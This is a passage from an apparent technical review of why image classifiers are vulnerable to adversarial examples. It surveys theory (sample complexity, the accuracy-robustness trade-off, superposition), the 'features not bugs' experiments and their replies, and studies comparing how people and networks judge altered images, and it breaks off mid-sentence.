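Neither team built a classifier with such errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also argues that the true limit depends on the labels, which these estimates leave out. Still, the measurements are strong evidence that concentration is not the main reason today's networks fail.

### More pixels and larger regions

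High dimension might matter through its effect on training. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the best possible robustness per pixel stays the same, however large the blocks. Yet ordinary networks trained on the enlarged digits were much easier to fool, and they attributed this to the training.

Malekzadeh Goradel's team shrank high-resolution photographs to between 64 and 400 pixels across and trained 192 networks on them. At higher resolutions, attacks succeeded with smaller changes per pixel, even on networks with defences. The team could not tell whether the images or the design of the networks caused this.

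Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and altered it until a CIFAR-10 network was at least 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in only 10 to 20. A region with so many dimensions fills most of the space, so every photograph of a dog is close to some image that the network confidently labels "cat". In a simplified model, the expected squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises from near zero to the maximum. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions tended to be more robust.

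This describes the failure well but only partly explains it. If the noise images needed only small changes to become "cats", they would have kept most of the dimensions of the noise they started from. The high dimension count would then largely be another way of saying that small changes work.

### Robustness may take more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a simple two-class problem. The class averages are θ and −θ, and each example is its class average plus random noise. The researchers chose the noise so that a single training example is enough for 99% accuracy. Robustness to L∞ changes of size ε then takes roughly ε²√d examples, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of dimensions. They proved that no learning method, including deep learning, can do much better.

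To see why, suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. A linear classifier can use the one training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier scores a new example. The average score is 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 950, so the classifier almost never makes errors.

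An attacker who may change each value by 0.5 can exploit the noise in the weights, because the drop in score depends on the weights' absolute sizes, which do not cancel. With 10,000 weights of average size about 2.5, the attack lowers the score by about 12,600, and the label changes. Averaging nine training examples instead reduces the noise to a third, so the attack lowers the score by only about 5,800 and the label stays correct.

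The number of training examples needed for robustness also depends on how the data are distributed. When every value is either −1 or +1, linear classifiers still need many extra examples, but a classifier that first rounds each value back to −1 or +1 does not. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding this rounding step to a network gave it nearly the best robustness known against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Robustness results on MNIST are therefore a poor guide to robustness on photographs, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

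An adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 resisted attacks on almost all its training images but on only 47% of test images, although it correctly classified 87% of unperturbed test images. This gap is consistent with a shortage of training data, but does not prove that more data would close the gap.

### A trade-off with accuracy, and a reply

More data would not help if the most accurate way of classifying images were fragile. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem where the most accurate classifier is fragile. Each example has one strong feature, which matches the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and d weak features, each equal to the label times a small number η, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

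With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has the correct sign 99.9% of the time, so an accurate classifier has to use them. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 toward the other class makes them look exactly like that class's weak features, and their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. To mislead a classifier that relied on the strong feature, the attacker would have to change that feature by about 1.

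Any classifier with 99% accuracy on this problem has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. This is because the strong feature disagrees with the label in 5% of natural examples, and a classifier that is wrong on only 1% of all examples can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases. The attack makes the other 95% of examples look exactly like these, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of that 95% right, which is 19%.

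Tsipras and colleagues also proved that a linear support vector machine trained in the ordinary way on data from this model has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Tanay and Griffin's objection to the linear argument does not apply to this data model, because each additional feature is a new weak clue and the total clean signal grows more slowly than the amount by which an attacker can change it. The data model also explains why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers, since every accurate classifier relies on the same weak features. Whether photographs contain such "non-robust features" has to be tested experimentally.

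In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is avoidable for real images because their classes are far enough apart. They measured the L∞ distance between each training image and the closest one with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

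| Dataset | Usual budget in their comparison | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class of the nearest possible image classifies every image correctly, even after any change smaller than r. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 27 grey levels, compared with the usual limit of 8 on the size of a change.

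The theorem is correct, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they seem that accuracy and robustness are compatible. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only a finite set of images. In thousands of dimensions, almost any two noisy examples are far apart. Even a large sample from Tsipras's model would easily pass the same test, because examples of different classes would be several units apart and perturbations are limited to 0.06. Yet no classifier for that model is both accurate and robust. People's ability to recognise slightly altered photographs is better evidence.

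*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives another reason to doubt that the trade-off is permanent. In a linear model without noise, training for robustness with the help of unlabelled examples does not reduce accuracy. Limited data may therefore be part of the reason real networks lose accuracy in robust training.

### The number of parameters

A classifier might also need to be larger to be robust. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved what they called a universal law of robustness. If a model with p parameters fits N noisy training examples in d dimensions with an error below the noise level, then somewhere its output must change at a rate of at least about √(Nd/p) per unit of L2 distance. Roughly N parameters are enough to fit the examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about Nd. The law applies to both deep and shallow models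 whose output varies smoothly with their parameters.

For ImageNet, Nd is 1,281,167 × 150,528, or about 193 billion. A network with AlexNet's 60 million parameters would have a rate of at least 57, ignoring constants. But the proof assumes data that concentrate much as the noise images do, and photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. If d were 20, close to what Salvatore's team estimated for a single class, the requirement would fall to about 26 million parameters. Many ordinary networks are larger than that and are still not robust, so having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness, even if having too few could make it impossible.

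### What gradient descent prefers

Even when a robust solution exists and the network is large enough to represent it, training may produce a different one. Gilmer and colleagues saw this on the two spheres when they started a simple network with parameters that classified every point correctly and then trained it further. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples. Training had made it more confident on typical points but worse on rare ones.

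Since 2022, several teams have proved results of this kind for two-layer ReLU networks. In 2023, Odelia Melamed, Gilad Yehudai and Gal Vardi considered data that vary in only some of the available directions. Training never changes the first layer's weights in the other directions, because the data there are always zero, which makes the gradient zero too. Those weights keep their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit. This explanation is close to boundary tilting, but it also gives a cause for the tilting. They also proved that smaller starting weights or regularisation make the network more robust in these directions. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that convolutional networks with entirely random weights also have adversarial examples.

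Spencer Frei and colleagues proved in 2023 that training can also produce a fragile classifier when the data come in well-separated clusters. Binghui Li and colleagues described the mechanism in 2024 as feature averaging. Suppose there are 100 clusters, half of them in each class, with centres at distance R from the origin and at right angles to each other. A classifier that picks the nearest centre withstands changes of up to about 0.7R. Gradient descent instead tends to learn one template per class, the sum of that class's centres. The boundary is then only R/√100, or 0.1R, from each centre, because a change can combine small steps away from every centre in one class and toward every centre in the other.

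Li's team proved that training the network to name each example's cluster, not just its class, restores robustness. Hancheng Min and René Vidal showed in 2024 that replacing the ReLU with a steeper function can also restore it. Whether training produces a fragile solution therefore depends on the labels and the design of the network, at least in these artificial problems. Nobody has proved the same for a deep network trained on photographs.

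## Laboratory tests of what networks rely on

In Tsipras's artificial problem, an accurate classifier has to use thousands of faint clues that an attacker can easily reverse. To find out whether photographs contain such clues, researchers have altered the training images or the network itself and observed how the network's behaviour changed.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines useful and robust features for a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f(x), scaled so that its average over all images is zero, is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. For each weak feature in Tsipras's problem, the average of y·f(x) is 0.03, and a shift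 of 0.06 lowers it to −0.03, so the feature is useful but not robust.

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They chose a new class for each training picture and used PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to alter the picture so that the network returned that class. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until the network labelled it "frog", then saved it with that label, although a person would still see a dog. They trained a second network from random weights on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered test pictures with their true labels.

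One training set had randomly chosen new labels, and another used a fixed rule that relabelled every dog as "frog", every cat as "deer" and so on. The fixed rule is the harder test. A network that learned from the visible dogs would label every test dog a frog, and would get the other classes wrong in the same way. A network can only do well by learning the faint frog pattern that the attack added to the dog pictures, and then detecting the same pattern in real frogs.

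| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. (Restricted ImageNet is harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it draws on are dogs.) The networks also scored 55% and 44% on the new CIFAR-10 photographs that Recht's team collected, so the result does not depend on quirks of the old test set.

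Ilyas's team repeated the experiment using an adversarially trained network to make the alterations. Under the fixed rule, the second network then gave the true label for only 5.8% of test pictures and the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog, for 65.5%, so it had learned the visible objects under the wrong names. When the ordinary network made the alterations, the second network gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted one only 16.2%. Those training pictures contained both visible and invisible patterns, and the network mostly learned the invisible ones.

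This is strong evidence that photographs contain patterns that predict the class but are invisible to people. These patterns may also be why attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures, and the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures. Five designs are a small sample for establishing a trend, however.

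### Removing the fragile patterns

If training on fragile patterns makes a network fragile, removing them from the training pictures should make it more robust. Ilyas's team could not remove them directly, so they used the features of a robust, adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training picture, they took another picture chosen at random and changed its pixels until the robust network's last layer of features gave nearly the same values for both. Patterns that did not affect those features still came from the random picture, so they had no connection with the label. The team then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures without any attacks.

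| Training method and pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from a robust network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
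| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training pictures raised robust accuracy from 4% to 48% at the smaller budget, so a deep network trained in the ordinary way need not be completely fragile. But the pictures were rebuilt using a network that had already gone through adversarial training, so this method still requires such training. The new network was also much less robust than the adversarially trained one.

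### Three replies

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these results. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first. Each then wrote his own version of the mislabelled-picture experiment and got it to work, so the disagreement was over how to interpret the result.

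Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the attack also slightly strengthens visible features, and that the second network learns from these. He trained a linear classifier on ten features that he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the randomly relabelled pictures, so part of the 63.3% probably comes from ordinary visible features. It scored 6.81% on the fixed-rule pictures, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-rule result is therefore more reliable, even though the second network's accuracy was lower there.

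Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify pictures correctly from wrongly labelled ones, even when the pictures are unaltered. He trained a network briefly, until it got about 63% of pictures right, and kept only the 18,768 training pictures that it got wrong, with its wrong answers as labels. A new network trained only on these mistakes scored 49.7% on the normal test. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothes, calling a dress an "8", for example. A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels read 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that even a network's wrong answers contain information about the network, and that a second network can use them to partly copy the first.

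Ilyas's team replied that this copying supports their view. When a network labels a horse "frog" because of its green background, the label carries real, if crude, information about frogs. If the first network's errors came from useless patterns, copying them would not help a second network classify new pictures.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples of that useless kind. His attack pushes one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten other networks, trained on the same data, at the right answer. This should cancel any pattern that the networks have in common. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the altered pictures fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time. They made a newly trained network give the chosen wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD examples. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment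 with his own examples, the second network scored 2.5% on true labels and 75.9% on shifted ones, which shows that it had learned nothing useful from the alterations.

His results with ordinary PGD were also less one-sided than the original ones. At 8/255, the second network gave the true label on 23.7% of test pictures and the shifted label on 40.4%, so visible features had more influence than hidden ones. With a large L2 budget of 2.5, the true label was more common, at 33.2% against 27.3%. How much a network learns from the hidden patterns evidently depends on the attack used to add them.

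Nakkiran also trained a fragile network on data with no fragile patterns. His pictures were entirely black or entirely white (−1 or +1), with noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and 10% of them had wrong labels. A simple linear rule can tell the two kinds apart even after an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. He trained an 18-layer residual network until it had memorised 10,000 such pictures, including the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 was then enough to alter its answer on almost every test picture. The network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

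In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted all this and said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They claim that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because the useful but fragile patterns would remain. That claim seems right, and it is much weaker than the title of their first paper.

Ilyas and colleagues measured the usefulness of features only for networks trained with labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes counting a feature as truly useful only if it also helps under other methods of training. This stricter definition matters for understanding what the hidden patterns are, but an attacker can exploit them in an ordinary classifier either way. Training a HOG or Fisher vector classifier on the fixed-rule pictures would be more informative for comparing old and new methods. If it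 also scored well above 10% on normal test pictures, designed features would be picking up the same hidden patterns.

### Superposition in toy networks

A second group of experiments examines how a network stores its features, rather than which patterns the images contain. The last layer of features in an 18-layer residual network has 512 numbers, from which the network computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes. The layer can represent more than 512 features by giving each one a direction in the 512-dimensional space instead of its own number, which is called superposition. That many directions cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference does little harm on ordinary images, as long as few features are present at once.

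An attacker can activate many interfering features at once. Suppose the reading of one feature includes 0.1 times the value of each of 50 others, and the attacker can change every feature by up to 0.1. Changing the feature itself moves the reading by 0.1. Changing the 50 others adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the total effect is 0.6, six times what it would be without superposition.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack. They used a toy network that compresses a list of 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to rebuild the list. Superposition means storing more features than there are numbers to hold them, and such a network stores more features when they are rarer, because they interfere with each other less often. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 versions, varying how often each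 feature was present from 10% to 100% of the time. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. The trend had one dip, where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. Making features rarer also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the networks look more robust, not less.

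When the researchers instead manipulated robustness through adversarial training, the toy networks stored fewer features. In one comparison, features overlapped on average about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) used a toy classifier. Each input lists some evidence for every class, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. Because this rule is exact, the team could check that an attack had fooled the network without changing the right answer. The network had to pass the evidence through a bottleneck, a layer with a limited number of dimensions. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, but attacks did succeed when it had fewer. In those cases,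 the changes PGD found nearly matched the ones the team had calculated from the overlaps between classes, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

Results from the toy classifier also suggest why attacks transfer between networks. Networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently when the evidence for different classes was unrelated, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the evidence for neighbouring classes tended to appear together, all the networks learned much the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

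Because the researchers changed the amount of compression themselves, these results show that superposition causes vulnerability in the toy task. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition a "sufficient (though not necessary)" condition. The linear classifier that told 3s from 7s shows why it is not necessary. That classifier computed a single score from 784 pixels, so it had no need to squeeze many features into few dimensions, but FGSM still fooled it on 99% of digits.

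In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi studied why adversarial training makes a network store fewer features. He used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis but made 30 of the 100 features strong, multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 faint, or "non-robust", multiplying theirs by 0.2. At all four levels of feature rarity he tested, the adversarially trained network dropped all 70 faint features and kept all 30 strong ones. The ordinary network kept all 100 at two of the levels. His explanation is that adversarial training discards fragile features, so the network has fewer to fit in.

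The perfect match is less impressive than it sounds, because the attack could completely swamp any faint feature and the network lost almost nothing by dropping such features. Elimadi set the attack budget at a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1 with these settings, and a faint feature is never larger than 0.2. The network also rebuilds lists instead of classifying them, so "non-robust" here means only that a feature is faint, whereas Ilyas's definition requires it to be useful for predicting a label. Elimadi describes the setup as an approximation and says the next step is to test real networks.

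### Superposition in image classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, so researchers cannot count them or directly set how many share a dimension. Gorton and Lewis measured this sharing, called superposition, indirectly. They started with 18-layer residual networks trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, another kind of network, to rebuild each one's internal values from a small number of active features, which should be harder when a network has more superposition. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks.

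Because the experiment varied the training directly, it is fair to conclude that adversarial training makes a network's internal values easier to rebuild. It is less certain that this means less superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they cannot think of another explanation, but a robust network may simply respond to less of the fine detail in a picture, which could make its internal values simpler however it arranges its features. The experiment also cannot show the reverse, that reducing superposition would make an image classifier more robust.

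Stevinson's team came closer to that by inserting a bottleneck just before the last layer of vision transformers. They measured how well the overlaps between classes in the last layer predicted an attack's side effects on the scores of other classes. For instance, an attack that makes a network label a truck as a car may also raise the score for "ship" and lower the one for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck, 0.59 with five dimensions and 0.16 with ten. The team did not report whether a tighter bottleneck made these networks easier to fool.

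Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. With two dimensions, all ten class scores are weighted sums of the same two numbers, so an attack cannot change one score without changing most of the others in a predictable way. With ten dimensions, one for each class, attacks still succeeded, but overlap between the classes explained little about them. These networks must therefore have other weaknesses. Superposition in earlier layers, which the test did not measure, may be one of them.

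### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all possible images, meaningful or not, that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. The regions they built from random noise, described in the previous section, are samples from these manifolds.

To estimate a manifold's dimension, they measured the variance λ of the samples in each independent direction and calculated the participation ratio,

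(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ).

If the samples vary equally in three directions, the participation ratio is 3. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, because one direction has most of the variance. The ratio is about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs.

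The two sets are not quite comparable, because the network's set contains everything it would accept, while the other contains only photographs that someone took. People would also recognise drawings of cats and photographs with some noise added, so 10 to 20 is probably too low for human perception. Still, samples from the ordinary network's manifolds look like pure noise, which no person would confidently call a cat.

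The team compared 18 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard and found that the average dimension fell to about 250 for the most robust. Some samples from one highly robust network, with a robust accuracy of 71.07% at 8/255, looked like horses, dogs or deer. Those classes had dimensions between 80 and 140.

This comparison could have counted against the hypothesis if robust networks had manifolds as large as those of ordinary ones. But it cannot show that the size of the manifolds causes the fragility. Adversarial training makes a network less likely to change its answer after small changes to an image. This makes it harder to alter noise until the network classifies it as a cat, and could also lower the measured dimension as a side effect. The 90% threshold is also a problem because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident even on test pictures they classify correctly, while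 ordinary ones are often above 95%. An image therefore has to be more extreme to reach the threshold on a robust network.

One of the 18 networks also fits the hypothesis poorly. It has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, but its manifolds have dimensions from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Evidently, a network can be much more robust than an ordinary one even when some of its manifolds fill nearly the whole space. Nobody trained any of the 18 specifically to have smaller manifolds. Training a network to have them without using adversarial examples, and then measuring its robust accuracy, would test cause and effect much better.

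The team found similarly large manifolds in CLIP, with over 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. The figure was just as high when they replaced the description of a bedroom with a string of random letters. This suggests that the dimension depends more on how easily an optimiser can steer the network from noise than on what the network has learned about any particular class.

### What Fisher vectors relied on

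Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not it belongs to the object, in classical classifiers as well as deep networks. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared a Fisher vector classifier with an AlexNet-style network on PASCAL VOC 2007 by tracing each decision back to regions of the image. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the score for a class among the inputs to the last step of the calculation, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this for each earlier step until every pixel has a share. To check the shares for Fisher vectors, they replaced image regions with random content, starting with those that had the largest shares. The score fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order, so the shares carried information about what the classifier used.

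| Class | Fisher vectors, average precision | Deep network, average precision | Main evidence for Fisher vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% | Wool texture, with some grass |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | Water below the boat |
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | A copyright tag in the corner |

Many of the horse photographs carried a photographer's copyright tag at the bottom left. The two classifiers scored almost the same on horses, but the Fisher vectors relied heavily on the tag while the network relied on the horse. When Bach and colleagues removed the tag from a photograph, the evidence map for the Fisher vectors changed completely, but the network's hardly changed. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the contest's organisers and participants did not notice the tags for many years. The tags appeared in both the training and test photographs, so relying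 on them raised the score.

Bach's team measured the use of background more generally by dividing the average share of a pixel outside the object's box by that of a pixel inside it. The Fisher vectors generally had the higher ratio, especially for boats, aeroplanes and indoor objects such as chairs and sofas. They used little background for cars and bicycles. Both appear in streets, so a street does not help to distinguish them.

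The designer of a feature does not control how the classifier uses it. SIFT describes edges, and the support vector machine learned from the labels to associate the edges of a copyright tag with horses. Unlike the hidden patterns in Ilyas's experiments, the tag is visible to anyone who looks for it, and removing it changes one area of the image rather than slightly changing the whole image. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether Fisher vectors resist adversarial perturbations.

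The comparison is also weak evidence that depth itself makes a classifier rely on the object. The network had trained on ImageNet and then on VOC 2012, whereas the Fisher vector classifier had only the VOC 2007 training photographs, where the tag was an unusually good clue. Bach and colleagues suggest that learning many classes helped the network rely more on features of the objects themselves, but they did not test this by training both classifiers on the same photographs. Deep networks can also learn incidental clues, as the BagNets did when they recognised a tench by the angler's fingers.

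## People and networks judging the same altered images

In attack experiments, researchers usually assume that a person would still label the altered picture correctly. Several teams have tested this by showing altered pictures to people under controlled conditions. Their results depend a lot on how long people look, which answers they can give and what kind of network the researchers used to design the changes.

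### Brief viewing

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed pictures to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds each. A burst of random patterns followed each picture to interrupt further processing in the brain. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The researchers had designed the changes to the pictures to fool ten convolutional networks at once, after adding a step that blurs the outer parts of the picture as the eye does. The changes were up to 32 grey levels per pixel value, which is eight times the usual limit for ImageNet and large enough to notice. With unlimited time, people generally still gave the right label.

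Any change of that size might cause errors at a glance, so the team also tested each change upside down, which kept its size but meant it no longer lined up with the picture. Two networks that had not been used to design the changes gave the answer the attacker intended for 57% to 89% of the pictures with upright changes. The upside-down changes altered fewer than 1.5% of their answers. The effect on people was much smaller. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same experiment, and estimate that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright changes than with the upside-down ones.

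To test whether the intact changes caused errors just by hiding the most useful parts of the animal, Elsayed's team included pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog". The change was slightly larger, at 40 grey levels. People who had to choose between "cat" and "dog" picked the attacker's class more than half the time. The same was true when the choice was between "snake" and "spider" or between two vegetables. Hiding parts of an aeroplane would not make it look more like a dog than a cat, so the changes must contain something that people, like the networks, associate with the class.

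### Unlimited viewing and a forced choice

Veerabadran's team then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 grey levels. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two altered copies of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. In the most careful version, the researchers altered one copy towards "cat" and the other towards a different wrong class, such as "truck". They asked about cats in some trials and trucks in others, and people's choices shifted with the question, so people were not simply choosing the sharper or less distorted copy.

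With changes of only 2 grey levels, people chose the copy that the attack favoured 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A network that was not used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. If the attack determines a share *s* of the choices and the rest are random guesses, the favoured copy is chosen *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 of the time. On that assumption, *s* is 4% for people and about 71% for the network.

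This is good evidence that people are sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, but not that they mistake one object for another, because the task gave them little else to base their answers on. When they had to label a single altered picture, they made few errors even at 16 grey levels.

In another experiment, people compared changes made using a transformer with changes made using a convolutional network, and more often chose the transformer's as closer to the target class. This may be because the transformer's changes followed the edges in the picture more closely. But when the team tested each network's changes separately, people chose the target class 52.5% and 51.5% of the time, a difference too small to be reliable.

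### Changes designed with robust networks

Changes designed with adversarially trained networks have a far larger effect on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed pictures for 200 milliseconds each to 119 people recruited online and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. They designed the changes with versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their adversarial training, using L2 budgets of up to 30.

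Image changes generated using the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. With changes generated using a network trained to resist attacks of L2 size 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture when the changes were at the maximum allowed size. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the images for longer, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference to how often the changes disrupted people's answers.

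Gaziv and colleagues call these changes small because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance, but they are large by the standards of most attacks. A distance of 30 is equivalent to changing each of a photograph's 150,528 values by about 20 grey levels, five times as much as a change of 4/255 to every value. Size alone does not explain the effect, because random noise of the same size does not change people's answers, and blending in a real photograph of the target category, within the same limit, did not make people choose that category.

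It is debatable whether these people were wrong, because if a picture of a dog has changed so much that most people call it a bird, "bird" may be the better label. The right label may therefore change within a budget of 30, whereas ordinary networks fail at a small fraction of that budget. The best robust networks came much closer to people, who needed changes about twice as large for the same level of disruption.

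### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can work out what a network has mistaken an image for. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. In most experiments, each image stayed on screen until the participant guessed which label "a machine" had given it. Many of the images were abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as objects, rather than slightly altered photographs.

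Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, which was usually between 80% and 98%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure made agreement look much stronger than it was. With 48 labels, a participant who matched the network on only two of 48 images counted as above chance. By this measure, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have "agreed" with the network. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the average agreement from the original data.

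| Images | Number of choices | Average agreement with the network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, one random wrong label | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, all labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
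| Altered 3D objects | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

In one of their new experiments, people chose among four labels for ten of the abstract patterns, so guessing would match the network's label 25% of the time. When the three alternatives were random, 100 people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. Another 100 people saw alternatives that shared obvious features with the pattern, and agreed only 28.5% of the time. For example, the network labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". On static-like images that the researchers made, people agreed with the network no more often than chance.

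Dujmović's team chose confusing competing labels, which made a low score likely. Even so, the comparison suggests people were mostly using colour and rough shape to rule out unlikely answers. Neither study provides much evidence about small changes to photographs. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in Goodfellow's altered panda.

### Noise, blur and texture

People and networks also respond differently to distortions not designed to cause errors. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested twelve kinds of distortion, usually with five or six participants each. The participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories, giving almost 83,000 answers in all. They did better than three well-known convolutional networks on nearly every distortion, slightly for low contrast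 and by more for noise, blur and rotation. Under strong noise, a 152-layer residual network labelled almost every picture "bottle".

Training a network on one distortion made it better than people at classifying images with that distortion, but the skill hardly carried over to other distortions. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on eight kinds of images that did not include salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They trained another without uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. Each network was only 11% to 14% accurate on the noise it had not seen, compared with about 6% for guessing. Networks trained on those kinds of noise were more than 70% accurate.

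Another difference is in how people and networks weigh texture against shape. For Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, the researchers used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another, to produce, for example, a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 such pictures to people for 300 milliseconds each and gave the same pictures to four networks. (In all, 97 people took part in the study's nine experiments.) The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

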